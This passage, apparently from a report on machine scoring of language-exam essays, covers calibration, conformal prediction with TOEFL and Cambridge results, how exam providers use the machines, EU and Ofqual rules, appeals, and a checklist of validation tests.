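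The scorer that agrees best with raters may not have the most reliable probabilities. In the TCF study, Wilkens and colleagues combined the ten trained versions of each system by majority vote. The most accurate system, soft labelling, had a calibration error of 0.15, while the plain encoder and two other systems had 0.08. A provider can often reduce this error by adjusting the probabilities using a separate set of scored essays. A prompted LLM can also produce a confidence estimate, but Williamson warns that the confidence measures of current AI systems don't necessarily reflect their accuracy.

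Disagreement between machine scorers may also warn that a score is wrong. The 961 TCF essays with many raters can be used to test this, because essays got more raters when the raters disagreed. Of the essays that some of four machine scorers got right and others got wrong, 87% had gone to the largest panel, of 55 raters, so the machines tended to disagree on essays that people also found hard. But 94% of the essays that all four got wrong had needed only nine raters. Comparing machines gives no warning if they all make the same mistake.

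### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible scores. The provider chooses how often the set should contain the reference score, for example 90% of the time. This share is called coverage. The usual method has four steps:

1. Set aside some scored essays that played no part in training. These are the calibration essays.
2. For each one, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the reference level. A high value means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
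3. Find the cut-off that about 90% of these values don't exceed.
4. For a new essay, include every level whose value is at or below the cut-off.

In symbols, the set for essay x is

C(x) = {y : 1 − p(y | x) ≤ q},

where p(y | x) is the probability of level y and q is the cut-off. Suppose q is 0.70, so that the set includes every level with a probability of at least 0.30. The essay from the earlier example, with 0.55 for B1 and 0.38 for B2, gets the set {B1, B2} and goes to a rater. An essay with 0.85 for B1 gets only B1, and the machine's score can stand.

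The method works even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated. Suppose there are 99 calibration essays and the cut-off is the 90th smallest of their values. If the new essay comes from the same population, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being at or below the cut-off. A poor model gives the same coverage but with larger prediction sets.

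*Beyond the Score* shows this on learner essays. The researchers fine-tuned two small generative models, aiming for 90% coverage, and tested them on 1,815 TOEFL essays and 373 scripts from the Cambridge First Certificate exam. Each essay or script was scored low, medium or high. The Cambridge bands group marks from a 40-point scale.

| Essays and model | QWK | Exact agreement | Coverage | Average levels in the set |
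|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL, Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 77% | 89% | 1.29 |
| TOEFL, Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.69 | 77% | 89% | 1.32 |
| Cambridge, Llama 3 8B | 0.28 | 66% | 88% | 1.74 |
| Cambridge, Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.16 | 65% | 95% | 2.30 |

Coverage was always close to or above the target, although agreement on the Cambridge essays was poor. Qwen reached 95% coverage on those essays by including an average of 2.3 of the three possible levels, which gives examiners very little information.

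A QWK of 0.16 alongside 65% exact agreement probably means that most of the essays were in one band, so always choosing that band would have done nearly as well. The researchers suggest instead that QWK penalized errors more heavily because of the original 40-point scale. That could be true only if they calculated QWK from the original marks, since QWK calculated from the three bands doesn't depend on that scale.

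An exam could send every essay with more than one plausible level to a human rater. On the TOEFL essays, Llama's first choice was wrong for 23%, and its set of plausible levels missed the official level for 11%. The set therefore included the right level alongside a wrong first choice for 12% of the essays, so referral would catch at least those, or about half of the errors. If no set was empty, raters would have to read between 15% and 29% of the essays. Up to 11% of all essays could still receive a wrong score that no person had seen. With Qwen on the Cambridge essays, at least 65% would have gone to raters, so using the model would have saved little work.

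### What the coverage guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over all essays. Coverage can be lower at rare levels, for a particular group of candidates, and among essays with only one plausible level, which are the ones the machine would score alone. If all of Llama's misses on the TOEFL essays were in one-level sets, about 15% of those sets would be wrong. A provider can calculate a separate cut-off for each level if it has enough calibration essays at the rare levels.

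The guarantee also requires the calibration essays and the new essays to be exchangeable, meaning that they could have come in any order from the same source. This condition can fail if the writing tasks change, if the mix of first languages changes, or if candidates learn how the machine scores. *Beyond the Score* names changes of topic and candidates as risks but doesn't test them. A provider can test them by calibrating on some writing tasks and measuring coverage on others. Any change to the model also requires a new cut-off.

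Finally, the set is meant to contain the reference score, so it also reproduces any severity in the human scores used for calibration.

### What exam providers do now

The TCF pairs its FIDELIA program with a human rater. Wilkens and colleagues, one of whom works for the exam's provider, explain that keeping human raters lets the provider monitor the machine continuously and make up for weaknesses such as its failure to detect off-topic answers. They also want to monitor how the machine performs on the new writing tasks the provider constantly introduces.

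LANGUAGECERT was more cautious when it published its study in December 2025. People still marked its academic writing test, and the provider called its approach "human-in-charge". Its machine still had to go through a comparison with several independent raters and a fairness study. Coniam and colleagues say the main reasons for automation are efficiency and consistency. They also cite doubts about marking without people, namely whether machines measure the whole of writing ability and how they handle unusual or very weak answers.

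Duolingo limits the machine's role by designing the score so that each rating from a language model covers only one component skill. Huang and colleagues quote Duolingo's explanation that scoring directly with deep learning "cedes both control and verifiability".

Wilkens and colleagues cite accounts of machine scoring in TOEFL and Pearson's English test, but these date from 2009 and 2019, so they don't show how the tests work in late 2026. Coniam and colleagues say that several high-stakes English tests still use only human raters for writing, but don't name the tests. A university that accepts TOEFL, Pearson, Cambridge or IELTS results should therefore ask each provider whether a machine can set a writing score without a human rater.

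Martin (2026), in *AI can improve test fairness, but human judgement remains vital*, reports on a panel at a Pearson admissions conference in November. Sarah Hughes, Pearson's director of assessment, research and validity, said that a test should use AI only where it makes the test stronger, and that the biggest question is why it uses AI at all. Speakers at the conference also said that universities should expect openness about how the AI works.

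The industry's case for going further rests partly on the faults of human raters. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* points out that raters get tired, shift their standards over time and disagree with each other. It argues that AI should be judged on whether it improves marking, even if it makes mistakes. That standard is fair, but the association's main example is weak evidence that AI meets it. In one unnamed project, a machine agreed with moderated marks on more than 91% of responses and referred low-confidence responses to people. Readers cannot tell whether 91% is excellent or poor without knowing the scoring scale, the type of task and how often two raters agreed.

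### The law in the European Union and England

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Providers of such systems have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, the rules for Annex III systems begin to apply on 2 December 2027. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since August 2026. The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. A system that conforms to the official standards counts as meeting the corresponding requirements of the Act, but by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

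The machine's role may affect its legal status. The Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts some systems that only check completed human work, and its preamble gives the example of software that looks for departures from a teacher's usual grading. The provider may therefore have fewer obligations if the machine checks a rater than if it scores candidates. The provider should take legal advice before relying on this exemption. It should also take advice on whether the learning-outcomes entry covers an exam that isn't part of a school or university course.

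In September 2023, Ofqual, England's exam regulator, told the organizations it regulates that using AI as the only marker breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) explains that the rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and that AI could make marking unfair through bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, a notice from the awarding body Gateway Qualifications, quotes the regulator's definition of an assessor as "a person". Better accuracy alone would therefore not make AI compliant as the only marker.

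Ofqual's position has not changed since. Its *Using AI in marking* (January 2026) calls AI "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking" but promising for checking human marking and training new markers. Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026, but its announcement says that the approach "remains the same", as given in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from BATOD, an association of teachers of the deaf.

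These rules are less clear about the middle roles. Williamson's paper says that AI as the sole or primary marker wouldn't comply, and that how much human involvement is enough is still an open question. Using a machine to check a human rater fits the stated policy well. A provider that wants to give a machine's rating the same weight as a person's, or to let it score clear cases alone, should ask the regulator first. The rules apply only to qualifications that Ofqual regulates, so the provider of an international exam also has to check whether its certificate is one of them.

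### Telling candidates and hearing appeals

Candidates should know before the exam whether a machine will score their writing, whether a person will read it too, and what happens if the two disagree. Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, organizations that use a high-risk Annex III system to make or assist decisions about people must tell those people that they are using it. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can also ask for an explanation of the system's part in it.

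Explaining a particular score is harder. Williamson compares several types of machine scorer and finds that experts can fully trace a mark only in the oldest, which combines hand-built features. A generative model can write a fluent explanation, but the explanation may not describe what produced the score. In Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026), Ofqual's head, Sir Ian Bauckham, says that students should be able to ask why they received a mark, and warns that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to administer if AI had been the primary marker.

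A qualified rater should review the essay without seeing the earlier scores and should base the explanation on the rubric. Running the machine again is not a proper review, because it may repeat its mistake or return a different score by chance. The provider also needs to keep the essay, the model's version, the prompt and the settings so that it can investigate errors after a hosted model has changed or disappeared.

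Successful appeals are useful but incomplete evidence of scoring errors. Candidates who passed by mistake have no reason to appeal, and some who scored too low can't afford to or don't know that they can. The TCF no longer re-marks exams on request, so its provider can't learn about new scoring errors that way. Providers that don't offer re-marking have an even greater need to send a random sample of finished essays to independent raters.

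Automation could also make it harder to find those raters. Williamson lists the loss of expertise among the risks of reducing human marking. The people who hear appeals and supply reference scores need regular practice, so a provider should keep enough routine marking for them.

### Conditions for trust

A provider can test each of the following conditions before the machine affects a result, and again after any major change. The provider should set the limits for passing each test in advance and base their strictness on the machine's role.

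| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| The reference scores are more reliable than one rater's | Have several raters independently score a random sample from the live exam, and estimate the remaining rater error |
| The machine is as accurate as the procedure it would replace | Compare both with the same reference, using QWK and mean squared error with confidence intervals |
| The machine and the rater make different errors | Rescore a random sample of essays on which they agreed, and count the wrong scores |
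| The criterion scores measure different things | Compare the machine's and the raters' profiles of strengths and weaknesses within each essay |
| The machine recognizes the best and weakest writing | Report recall at each level, with the number of essays and an exact interval |
| Severity does not change who passes | Apply the exam's real pass mark, and count wrongful passes and wrongful fails |
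| Scores stay the same over time | Rescore fixed anchor essays on a schedule and before every change of model or prompt |
| Candidates with equal ability get equal scores | Compare errors across groups among candidates with the same human score, with enough essays to detect a gap that matters |
| The score depends on the answer and not on tricks | Pair good essays with the wrong tasks, and add padding, memorized passages and hidden instructions |
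| The machine's certainty is reliable | Measure the error rate among clear cases at each level and on writing tasks not used for calibration |
| A candidate can get an error corrected | Put essays with known scoring errors through the appeal procedure, and count how many the reviewers correct |
| The whole procedure gives sound results | Run past exams through the full scoring and adjudication rules, and check against trusted scores every candidate whose result changes |
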